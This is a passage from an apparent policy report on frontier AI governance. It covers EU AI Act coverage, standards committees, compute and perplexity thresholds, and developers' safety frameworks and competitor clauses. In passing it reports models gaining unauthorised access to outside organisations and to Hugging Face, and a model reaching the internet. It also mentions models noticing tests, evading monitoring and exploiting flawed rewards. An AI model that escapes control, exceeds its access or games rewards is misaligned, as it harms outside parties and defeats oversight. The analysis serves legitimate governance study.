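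In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations in a separate incident. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. California's attorney general could also investigate the companies, but the EU can threaten them with a much larger fine if they don't cooperate.

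Whether the Act covers these incidents is disputed. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers quoted in the press argue that this puts the escapes outside the AI Office's authority. But the Act also requires developers of the most capable models to reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as its release or use. The Commission could argue that a company that already sells such models in Europe can't treat an attack on outsiders as mere testing. The companies could reply that the duty did not apply because the escaped models were not yet on the market.

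Universities and small companies also benefit from the Act's research exemption, and its drafters probably had ordinary laboratory work in mind, so it is weak evidence of regulatory capture. But frontier developers now have a strong interest in a broad reading. If courts accept one, a model could remain outside the Act during the most dangerous phase of its life, until the company decides to sell it. A narrower ruling would give the AI Office authority over internal testing without any change to the law's text.

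## Technical standards and the measures that decide who is covered

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants in the EU will have to make it accurate and robust, but the AI Act doesn't specify how accurate, or how to test it. The Act leaves such details to technical standards written by committees of engineers, consultants and officials. A law also needs a way to measure AI models or their developers to determine which of them it covers. Frontier developers can influence both the standards and the measurements, because they can send people to the committees and they hold the figures on which coverage depends.

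### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

European standards are voluntary, but a standard gains legal effect when the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal as a harmonised standard. A company that follows it can then claim a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements the standard covers, as Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*. The company must still obey the law, and an authority can still try to show that its product breaks it. But because the Commission has already accepted the standard, the company doesn't have to defend its method in detail, as it would if it used its own.

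The presumption matters more because many companies will assess themselves. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) notes that self-certification is enough for most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately from regulated products, with remote biometric identification the main exception. The maker of recruitment software could follow the standard, check its own work and start selling, though authorities may still investigate later.

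A single verb in a technical standard can decide what a company has to do, because "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. If a draft says the provider "shall" compare error rates for men and women, and the final version says "should", the comparison becomes optional without any legislature voting on it.

### One standard's path through the committee

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system, meaning internal procedures for designing, testing and monitoring a product. In 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards in ten areas, including this one. It later updated the request to match the final Act, under the number M/613. The two bodies gave the work to a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, whose draft on quality management is called prEN 18286. A draft like this normally goes through five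 steps:

1. Experts from national delegations write the text in a working group.
2. An annex, known as Annex Z, matches the standard's clauses to the provisions of the Act. Consultants appointed by the Commission check the match.
3. National standards bodies put the draft out for public comment and vote on it.
4. They hold a formal vote on the revised text.
5. The Commission decides whether to cite the standard in the Official Journal.

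In October 2025 prEN 18286 became the first of these drafts to reach public comment, after the Commission's original deadline for all ten areas had passed. That month CEN and CENELEC agreed to speed up the late standards. A draft that won the vote at the comment stage could skip the formal vote, and small groups of experts would finish the slowest texts. These changes save time, but fewer people settle the wording and there are fewer chances to object.

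The standards as a whole were still not ready in mid-2026, when legislators postponed most of the high-risk duties to December 2027. A slow committee can delay a law, which gives companies that dislike the law a reason to slow the committee's work. There is no good evidence that any company held up JTC 21 on purpose, and the work is hard enough to explain much of the delay. A test belongs in a standard only if independent laboratories can run it and get similar results. Bisconti and Galisai point out that an AI model may answer the same question differently each time, that its developer may update it every few weeks, and that small changes in the test data can cause large drops in performance.

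The ten areas cover high-risk systems, not general-purpose models, so JTC 21 affects frontier developers mainly through products that they or their customers build. Developers can use the code of practice to show that their general-purpose models comply until harmonised standards exist. Whoever writes those standards will be able to offer developers a presumption of conformity, which they don't get by following the code.

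### Who prevails in a standards committee

The political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli studied international standards for products and financial reporting in *The New Global Rulers* (2011), drawing on surveys of American and European companies. They found that companies need technical expertise and money to influence a standard, but that those that get their way also learn of a proposal early and arrive with a position that their whole national industry supports. Learning early matters because committees rarely reopen an approach once they have settled on it, so companies that come late can only adjust the details.

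In product standards, this favoured European companies over American ones. A European country typically has one national standards body, which passes information to its companies and speaks for them abroad, whereas American companies were spread across many competing organisations. The finding is a reason not to assume that American AI developers dominate JTC 21 just because they are rich, though they can join national delegations through their European offices.

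JTC 21 can also adopt standards directly from the international bodies ISO and IEC, whose AI subcommittee began work in 2018, three years before the Commission proposed the AI Act. Lewis and colleagues worry that this route further dilutes the influence of Europe's small companies and campaigners. But the Act limits what JTC 21 can adopt. Although ISO and IEC already had an AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, JTC 21 wrote a separate one because the international text was not designed around the risks to health, safety and rights that the Act addresses.

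Corporate Europe Observatory's report *Bias Baked In* (2025) found that about 55 percent of the 143 JTC 21 members it identified worked for companies or consultancies. This count doesn't isolate frontier developers, and membership doesn't show whose wording the committee accepts. The finding does fit Lewis and colleagues' explanation that writing standards is slow, highly technical work, which large multinationals can pay teams of experienced people to do for years, while universities, small companies and nonprofits struggle to keep up.

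The usual defence of companies' role in writing standards is that they have the expertise. A committee without practising engineers might require a test that nobody can perform, or one that was out of date before the standard appeared. This is a good argument for including developers, but it applies less well to questions that engineering can't answer. For example, how often a hiring tool should be allowed to wrongly reject qualified applicants depends on how much weight one gives to their interests. Bisconti and Galisai think separate standards for each sector should set such limits, rather than a general AI standard, because an error rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. Until those sector standards exist, a company could meet the general standard by documenting a limit it chose itself.

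Outsiders have also had trouble reading the finished standards, because standards bodies fund themselves by selling copies. In 2024 the European Court of Justice ruled that there was an overriding public interest in free access to harmonised standards. ISO and IEC have since gone to court to protect the practice of selling them. A campaigner who had to buy every standard before checking a company's claims would be at a further disadvantage to the companies that helped write the standards.

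### The developers' own forum

Frontier developers also produce guidance outside standards bodies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes short briefs and longer technical reports on subjects such as testing models for dangerous capabilities and using outside assessors. In 2025 its members agreed to share information with one another about vulnerabilities and threats.

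The Forum's guidance is voluntary, and its clearest adopters are the Forum's own members. In November 2024 the Forum published a brief on what a safety framework should contain. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published frameworks, so the brief partly described what they were doing. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs about three months later. They may have drawn on the brief, but they had also promised at the Seoul summit to publish frameworks by then, so the timing is weak evidence that the brief influenced them.

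The guidance could gain some legal weight through California's SB 53, which requires large developers to describe how they use "industry-consensus best practices". It is an obvious source for such practices because six leading companies produced it together. But the law gives it no presumption of conformity. Citing the Forum helps a developer complete a required part of its framework, but the developer would still have to follow the rest.

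### Counting the operations used in training

Legislators want to pick out potentially dangerous models without having to test every model first. Most of the laws on frontier AI use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training. For the main stage of training, a common rule of thumb is

*training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.*

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and pieces of words that the model learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and only these active parameters count.

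Training a model with 500 billion active parameters (5 × 10^11) on 20 trillion tokens (2 × 10^13) takes 6 × 5 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^25 operations. That is six times the EU's threshold of 10^25, so the AI Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. But it is below the 10^26 threshold in California and New York, so neither state counts it as a frontier model.

The EU's threshold is also more flexible. The Commission can apply the extra duties to a model below the threshold if it judges the model capable enough, and a developer can argue that a model above it poses no systemic risk. The Commission may also adjust the threshold without a new law, whereas only the legislature can change California's.

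A fixed compute threshold becomes less useful over time because, as the research group Epoch AI explains, better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of about six each year. If that rate holds, a capability that takes *C* operations today will take *C* / 6^*t* operations in *t* years. The table follows a capability that at first takes 3 × 10^26 operations.

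| Years later | Operations needed | Above 10^26 (US states)? | Above 10^25 (EU)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 5 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 8.3 × 10^24 | No | No |

In two years, developers could produce the same dangerous capability with too little compute to exceed either threshold. The compute needed would fall from 6 × 10^25 to 10^25 in one year, and the EU's presumption applies only above 10^25. Sixfold is an average and progress may be uneven, but even a threefold gain each year would take the capability in the table below the EU's threshold in just over three years. A fixed threshold can also become too broad, because as computing gets cheaper, more developers will cross it with models that are no longer near the frontier.

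### What Anthropic's disclosure changes

This had already begun to happen by the end of 2026. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 operations to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, these totals already include reinforcement learning, a later stage that trains a model by rewarding good answers, so it doesn't push them over 10^26.

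One participant in the thread, Vladimir Nesov, had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models each took about 3 × 10^26 operations. After the disclosure, he concluded that several of them were probably below 10^26, which is California's threshold. A well-informed outsider had therefore probably placed several models above the threshold by mistake. The state would face the same difficulty, since the developer has the records and anyone else has to estimate.

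Anthropic almost certainly remains subject to SB 53, because a developer that has trained even one model above the compute threshold counts as a frontier developer. "Most" implies that some models exceeded it, and Nesov thinks that the strongest, Mythos and Fable, probably did. But some duties apply to individual models. For instance, a developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, but a model below the threshold doesn't require one, however capable it is. Anthropic generally publishes reports on its main models anyway, though another company might not.

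A threshold for developers works differently from one for models, because better training methods don't change a company's revenue. SB 53 uses both kinds, and its full duties apply only to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. A rich company whose models all stayed below 10^26 training operations would have no duties under the law. The FRONTIER Act would instead select companies by their revenue and their spending on AI development.

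| What the law uses | Rich developer, capable model below the compute line | Small developer, model above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute only | Not covered | Covered |
| Revenue or spending only | Covered | Not covered |
| Both, as in SB 53 | Not covered, unless it has trained another model above the line | Basic duties only |

Tests based on revenue or spending miss a small company that reaches a dangerous capability while spending little. This was unlikely when every frontier model needed an enormous training run, but it becomes more likely as efficiency improves. BackslashN, who started the thread, thought Kaplan's figures were very bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, since a hidden project would need less hardware than the agreements' designers assumed. Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous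 capabilities take. He guessed that Fable took 3 × 10^26 operations and that the newest methods are three times as efficient, in which case matching it would still take 10^26.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limiting a result of training instead of the amount of computing. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it in shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns from a huge body of writing and code. At each point in a test text, the model gives some probability *p* to the token that really comes next. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, known as the loss:

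*loss = the average of −ln p over all the tokens in the test.*

A lower loss means better predictions. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test, which consists of internal code that the company keeps out of training. If the loss uses the natural logarithm, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37 percent. OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, which corresponds to a probability of 47 percent. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, a probability of about 50 percent, but does not know what they will be.

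He proposes "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a definite milestone, such as a successor to today's practice of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning. The limits would be based on "perplexity and other measurements", according to the passage Davidmanheim (2026) quotes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*.

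A perplexity limit would catch improvements that a training compute threshold can miss. A more efficient training method can let a model stay under the compute threshold, but it also lowers the model's loss, and therefore its perplexity. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when someone is testing them, which would make ordinary tests of behaviour less reliable.

Recent progress explains some of the urgency. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that part of the acceleration comes from the way OpenAI measured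 its models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test contains little data.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that labs should agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people, and should have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the agreement.

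### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan replied on 4 December, in the article that disclosed Anthropic's use of compute. He welcomed OpenAI's figures, published Anthropic's own and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit, the first being that it ignores everything a model learns after pretraining. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) give the scores he used, which come from Anthropic's internal index of overall capability.

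| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A falling limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, although o3 was more capable. Mowshowitz finds the same problem over a longer period. OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because nearly all the progress came from later stages of training. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed most of that progress.

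Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. A developer could change its training methods so that the loss looks worse while the finished model is just as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, give an extreme example. If a company trained its model never to write the letter Z, the model would give zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its loss on ordinary text would be infinite, yet it could still be very capable. An auditor would notice that trick at once, but a company might find subtler ones. It might also change its methods for honest reasons, and it would be hard to tell whether it was cheating.

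His last objection is that limiting only pretraining to slow AI down would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. In that stage, a model practises on tasks and learns to do whatever is rewarded, even when a task rewards the wrong thing. Anthropic uses thousands of these training environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

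These objections apply more to a limit based on loss alone than to Pachocki's proposal. He also called for other measurements, and he acknowledged that perplexity misses progress outside pretraining and is hard to compare across labs. Kaplan would add measures of a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The two companies' positions are closer than they may appear from the public exchange, although neither company has said at what number it should stop its own work.

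Larsen and colleagues accept most of the criticisms and still support the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance. They would rather have an imperfect standard that developers can tighten later than none. They worry most that companies would keep discovering better training methods that the limit stopped them from using. If the agreement collapsed, or a company left it, the stored-up improvements could produce a sudden jump in capability. They would therefore limit research on training methods too, although compliance with that limit would be much harder to check than a score.

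### Whom each measure would bind

The limits would affect developers unevenly even if nobody cheated. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one company splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their models' losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69, and the second model seems to have entered the range that Pachocki warns about. A limit on loss per token would therefore stop Anthropic first, which gives it a commercial reason to object as well as a technical one. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion.

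OpenAI's interests are less clear. A common limit usually restricts the leader most, because the others may keep improving until they reach it. But each company measures loss on its own private code, so readers can't tell from the published figures which company leads in pretraining. A company that expected its advantage to come from reinforcement learning would lose little by accepting the limit. Publishing the scores did put OpenAI at some disadvantage, since competitors can use them to see where it stands.

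| Measure | Whom it would bind first | What it would miss | Who has the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Developers with the largest training runs | Equally capable models trained more efficiently | The developer |
| Revenue or spending | The richest companies | Small developers with dangerous models | The developer, through its accounts |
| Perplexity | Developers with the strongest pretraining | Progress from reinforcement learning | The developer, on its own code |
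| Capability after training | Developers of the strongest finished models | Abilities that a model hides or that nobody tests for | The developer, or an outside tester with access |

None of these measures would bind a developer that refused to join a voluntary agreement, which is one reason to write one into law. A legislature could also require developers to let someone else do the measuring. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build one set of test text for every company, and The Rupture Brief reports that Kaplan suggests placing outside evaluators inside the labs. Without such an arrangement, a developer would choose the test, run it on its own model and announce whether it had reached the point where it must stop.

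## Voluntary safety frameworks and the argument from competition

Frontier developers began publishing safety frameworks in 2023, before any law required them to. Anthropic published the first one, promising to stop training and releasing more capable models if it could not keep their risks acceptable. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that a developer that pauses alone lets less careful ones take the lead. If that is right, competition limits how strict a voluntary framework can be.

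### Why firms regulate themselves

In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett explain why a profit-seeking firm may adopt safeguards that no law demands. Citizens can obtain a law only by organising, which costs them time and money. If firms already provide most of what the law would, a campaign has too little left to gain. Citizens will not bother to organise as long as

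*value of the law − value of the voluntary safeguards ≤ cost of organising.*

If a rule is worth 100 to the public and campaigning for it costs 30, firms can forestall the campaign by providing safeguards worth 70. The public is no worse off, since a successful campaign would also have left it with 70. The firms are better off because they avoid a political fight and can choose the cheapest way to provide the safeguards.

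Maxwell and colleagues looked for this effect in American data on toxic emissions. Emissions fell faster in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, as the model predicts if firms fear a campaign. This supports the theory but does not prove it, because people in those states may also have put pressure on companies in other ways.

Developers can lower the figure of 70 by lobbying. If lobbying raises the cost of a successful campaign from 30 to 50, safeguards worth 50 are enough to avoid a law. If it instead cuts the campaign's chance of success to one in two, the public can expect only half of what the law would add, and safeguards worth 40 are enough. A developer can therefore avoid a law by offering more safety or by making the law harder to pass.

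The model works less well if the public can't see the safeguards or the firm can withdraw them later. Campaigners may need years to rebuild a coalition that has broken up, far longer than a company needs to rewrite a promise. Firms also have a reason to leave adopting safeguards to their competitors, because forestalling a law benefits every company in the industry, including those that did nothing.

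### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and badly damaged the chemical industry's reputation. The main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of codes on safety and pollution that its members had to adopt from 1989. The association did not require outside checks in the early years, and it did not expel members that fell short.

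Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to belong to the programme. Members improved no faster than non-members, and the evidence suggested they improved more slowly. In a 2013 study using a longer run of data, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme.

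King and Lenox blame the lack of sanctions. A company with a bad record has the most to gain from a respectable label, and if nobody checks, it gets the label without changing anything. The association later made members obtain outside certification.

A company's signature on a joint AI commitment is therefore weak evidence that the company is careful. The comparison isn't exact, since journalists and researchers can watch a handful of frontier developers more closely than anyone could watch hundreds of chemical companies. But King and Lenox could measure what the chemical companies did only because federal law made factories report their toxic emissions. Researchers studying AI developers mostly have to rely on what the companies choose to publish.

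### Did AI developers keep their promises?

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models before release and protect them from theft. Nine more companies joined later. Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues scored all 16 on their public record in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

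A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. A company may guard its weights well but say little about it, partly because details would help thieves. Wang and colleagues' main recommendation is therefore that companies making public commitments should also disclose how they meet them, in a form that others can verify.

The Seoul commitments are easier to check, because each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 12 companies, including Anthropic, with such frameworks in early 2026. So at least eight of the 20 signatories still had not produced one a year after the deadline.

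Existing frameworks leave a lot out. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues graded 12 of them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored 52 percent, so much of the shortfall comes from omitting measures that at least one other developer considered practical enough to include. The scores apply only to the documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down.

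Companies have also been slow to keep some of their promises. Google, which signed both sets of commitments, released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's safety document about three weeks later. Google had labelled the first release experimental, but the public could already use the model.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It tied levels of capability to packages of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause if a model was about to reach a level and the matching safeguards weren't ready. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

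The promise always had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace through successive versions of Anthropic's framework. In 2023 it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception, allowing itself to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. If it did so, Anthropic said, it would also invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

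Many people missed the exception, which was in a footnote. Williams and Freund say Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it. Critics complain that employees had cited the policy as proof that the company would stop if it had to.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows how often the company has revised its own rules. The table lists the main changes, along with Williams and Freund's account of the exception.

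| Version | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promise to pause, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Exception extended to careless competitors; longest gap between full assessments raised from three months to six |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New capability thresholds; promise to define the next level's tests in advance dropped |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
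| 3.0 | February 2026 | Promise to pause dropped; regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals added |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | An independent trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Threshold for automated research redefined; fully unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all with regular clearance |

Some of these changes made the policy stricter. The May 2025 change made it easier to meet, eight days before Anthropic announced that it was applying the affected standard for the first time. The company explained that the main danger at that level was that many users would trick the model into helping with weapons, and that few employees were capable of stealing it. This explanation is reasonable as far as it goes, but outsiders can't tell whether a company changed a standard to correct it or to make it easier to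 pass.

There is some evidence that the policy changed what Anthropic did. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's 2026 rewrite, credits it for the effort Anthropic put into filters that stop people from misusing its models for chemical and biological weapons. The filters needed help from many teams with other priorities, and he thinks the work would otherwise have been neglected. Karnofsky is judging his own employer, but his account is specific, and he is less positive about the policy's effect on security.

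### The February 2026 split

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic describes the industry-wide measures as recommendations that it cannot commit to following alone.

The two lists differ most for the most capable systems, which could automate the work of a top research team. Anthropic recommends that every developer of such a system make a strong argument that even state-backed groups could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require "Security Level 4", a standard from the research organisation RAND meant to withstand state-backed hackers. Anthropic's own plan is to fund ambitious security research, keep and analyse logs of its critical development work, test its models' behaviour and safeguards, and publish its findings.

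Anthropic weakened its commitment to stronger safeguards in the future, but Williams and Freund stress that it did not lower any already in place. In return, it now publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers some models that Anthropic uses only internally and must explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. If the explanation depends heavily on the claim that competitors would create the danger anyway, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must approve the report.

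Anthropic still judges most of this itself. It has to get an outside review only if the trust asks for one, or if a report covers a "highly capable" model and redactions keep readers from assessing the conclusions. A model counts as highly capable when it crosses the threshold for automated research, and Anthropic has redefined that threshold several times.

Under the July 2026 definition, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research. Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a baseline year in which better hardware and better methods together produce a ninefold scale-up. At double the rate, a single year would contain two years' progress, an 81-fold scale-up (9 × 9).

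The definition also covers the case where AI does much of the research but the overall rate of progress stays level because other sources of progress slow down. Anthropic decided that such a model would not cross the threshold on the second test, arguing that the trend would probably continue rather than accelerate. That may be correct, but the decision also delays the company's strongest duties, and Anthropic did not need anyone outside the company to agree to it.

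### Three competitor clauses

A competitor clause is a passage in a safety framework that makes safeguards depend on what rival developers do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have one.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two main levels of dangerous capability, "High" and "Critical." OpenAI will not release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. The company may relax its requirements if it confirms that another developer has released a system at one of these levels without comparable protection. It must then announce the change, find that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the competitor.

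Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its framework that some safeguards do society little good unless all the relevant developers adopt them. It presented these safeguards as recommendations for the industry and said that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted them too. Anthropic took a similar position a year later, but Google's attracted much less criticism, probably because Google had never promised to pause.

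| | Anthropic, from February 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Safeguards it expects to maintain alone | Full safeguards | Recommendations for everyone |
| What changes them | A clear lead, or proof that competitors are safe | A competitor's unsafe system | What the rest of the industry adopts |
| Direction | Up | Down | Either |
| Conditions on using the clause | Board and trust approve if competitors' risks justify going ahead | Public notice; no meaningful rise in overall risk; stay ahead of the competitor | None stated |

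The starting point matters because developers know little about one another's safeguards. A company that can't find out what its rivals are doing has to keep its protections high under a clause like OpenAI's, but may keep them where they are under Anthropic's new clause. Anthropic accepts that it will often not know whether its conditions apply.

Its clause requires a delay in two situations. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. And if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their safety before going on. (A third provision, to copy any better safeguard that costs no more than it cost the competitor, doesn't require a delay.)

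One careless competitor is enough to prevent the second situation. If there were three rivals, each with a 70 percent chance of proving its safety to Anthropic, the chance that all three would do so would be 34 percent (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). So the clause requires no delay when the race is close and a competitor is careless, which is the case Anthropic says it is most worried about. Since April 2026 the company has added that it might pause anyway, which leaves the decision to its judgement at the time.

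### OpenAI's revisions in 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal duties in California and Europe, and kept its separate Preparedness Framework as the basis of its voluntary safety work. Three months later it announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models had advanced beyond what it was designed to handle.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, gives two reasons for the change. A model called Astra looked likely to reach the Critical level for hacking, and an unreleased model had already broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI had not been running its monitoring system on the unreleased model because, according to Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. A framework that assigns safeguards by capability fails if the developer misjudges the capability.

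OpenAI then made stricter monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. The new system checks every token and uses about 20 percent more computing, so a rival that skipped it could do the same training with about 17 percent less (1 − 1/1.2). OpenAI accepted this disadvantage without waiting for other developers, which suggests that competition had not made every burdensome safeguard impossible.

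On 1 September OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold, the first model it had placed at that level. OpenAI made that judgement under its own rules, in which an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. The *Financial Times* had reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing such risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI says the team still exists.

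Later that month, OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, writing that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, an "aspirational north star". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that the company also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

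### The argument from competition

Anthropic defends dropping its promise by pointing out that the danger to the public depends on what all developers do. If the most careful developer pauses and the others don't, powerful AI still arrives at nearly the same time, but from companies with weaker protections. The careful developer also loses much of its ability to do safety research on the newest models and to influence other developers. Its pause might therefore leave everyone less safe.

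*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, also argues that a company can influence its competitors by setting a good example. Amodei asks recruits who join because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and thinks it works best when the company setting the example is in the lead, though he admits that a leading company also speeds up the whole field.

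OpenAI similarly argues that a laboratory that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors, and says that its own pause hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

This argument has considerable merit. Williams and Freund, who at first disliked Anthropic's change, agree that the collective action problem is real. They add that the old promise gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger enormous costs or a pause. Karnofsky says the company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to have the required security ready by then without a slowdown that amounted to a pause. In their view, it was better to say so openly than to leave in place a promise the company was unlikely to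 honour.

But the argument is weaker if the gap between developers is large or the pause is short. A company that is a year ahead can wait three months and still lead. The argument also depends on other developers not pausing too. Williams and Freund think a pause by a leading developer would have been a credible signal of danger and might have led others to act. Karnofsky, though, expects that, at least in today's politics, the company would look alarmist and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit.

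Nobody has tested these predictions properly. OpenAI's pause lasted 11 days. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that in November 2026 Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, mainly to improve its security and the model's alignment. Both companies acted alone, which shows that a unilateral delay is possible, but neither stopped long enough to risk losing the lead.

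### A two-stage game

Developers helped bring about the lack of a binding law, but the argument from competition treats it as outside their control. The following game uses made-up numbers to separate these two points.

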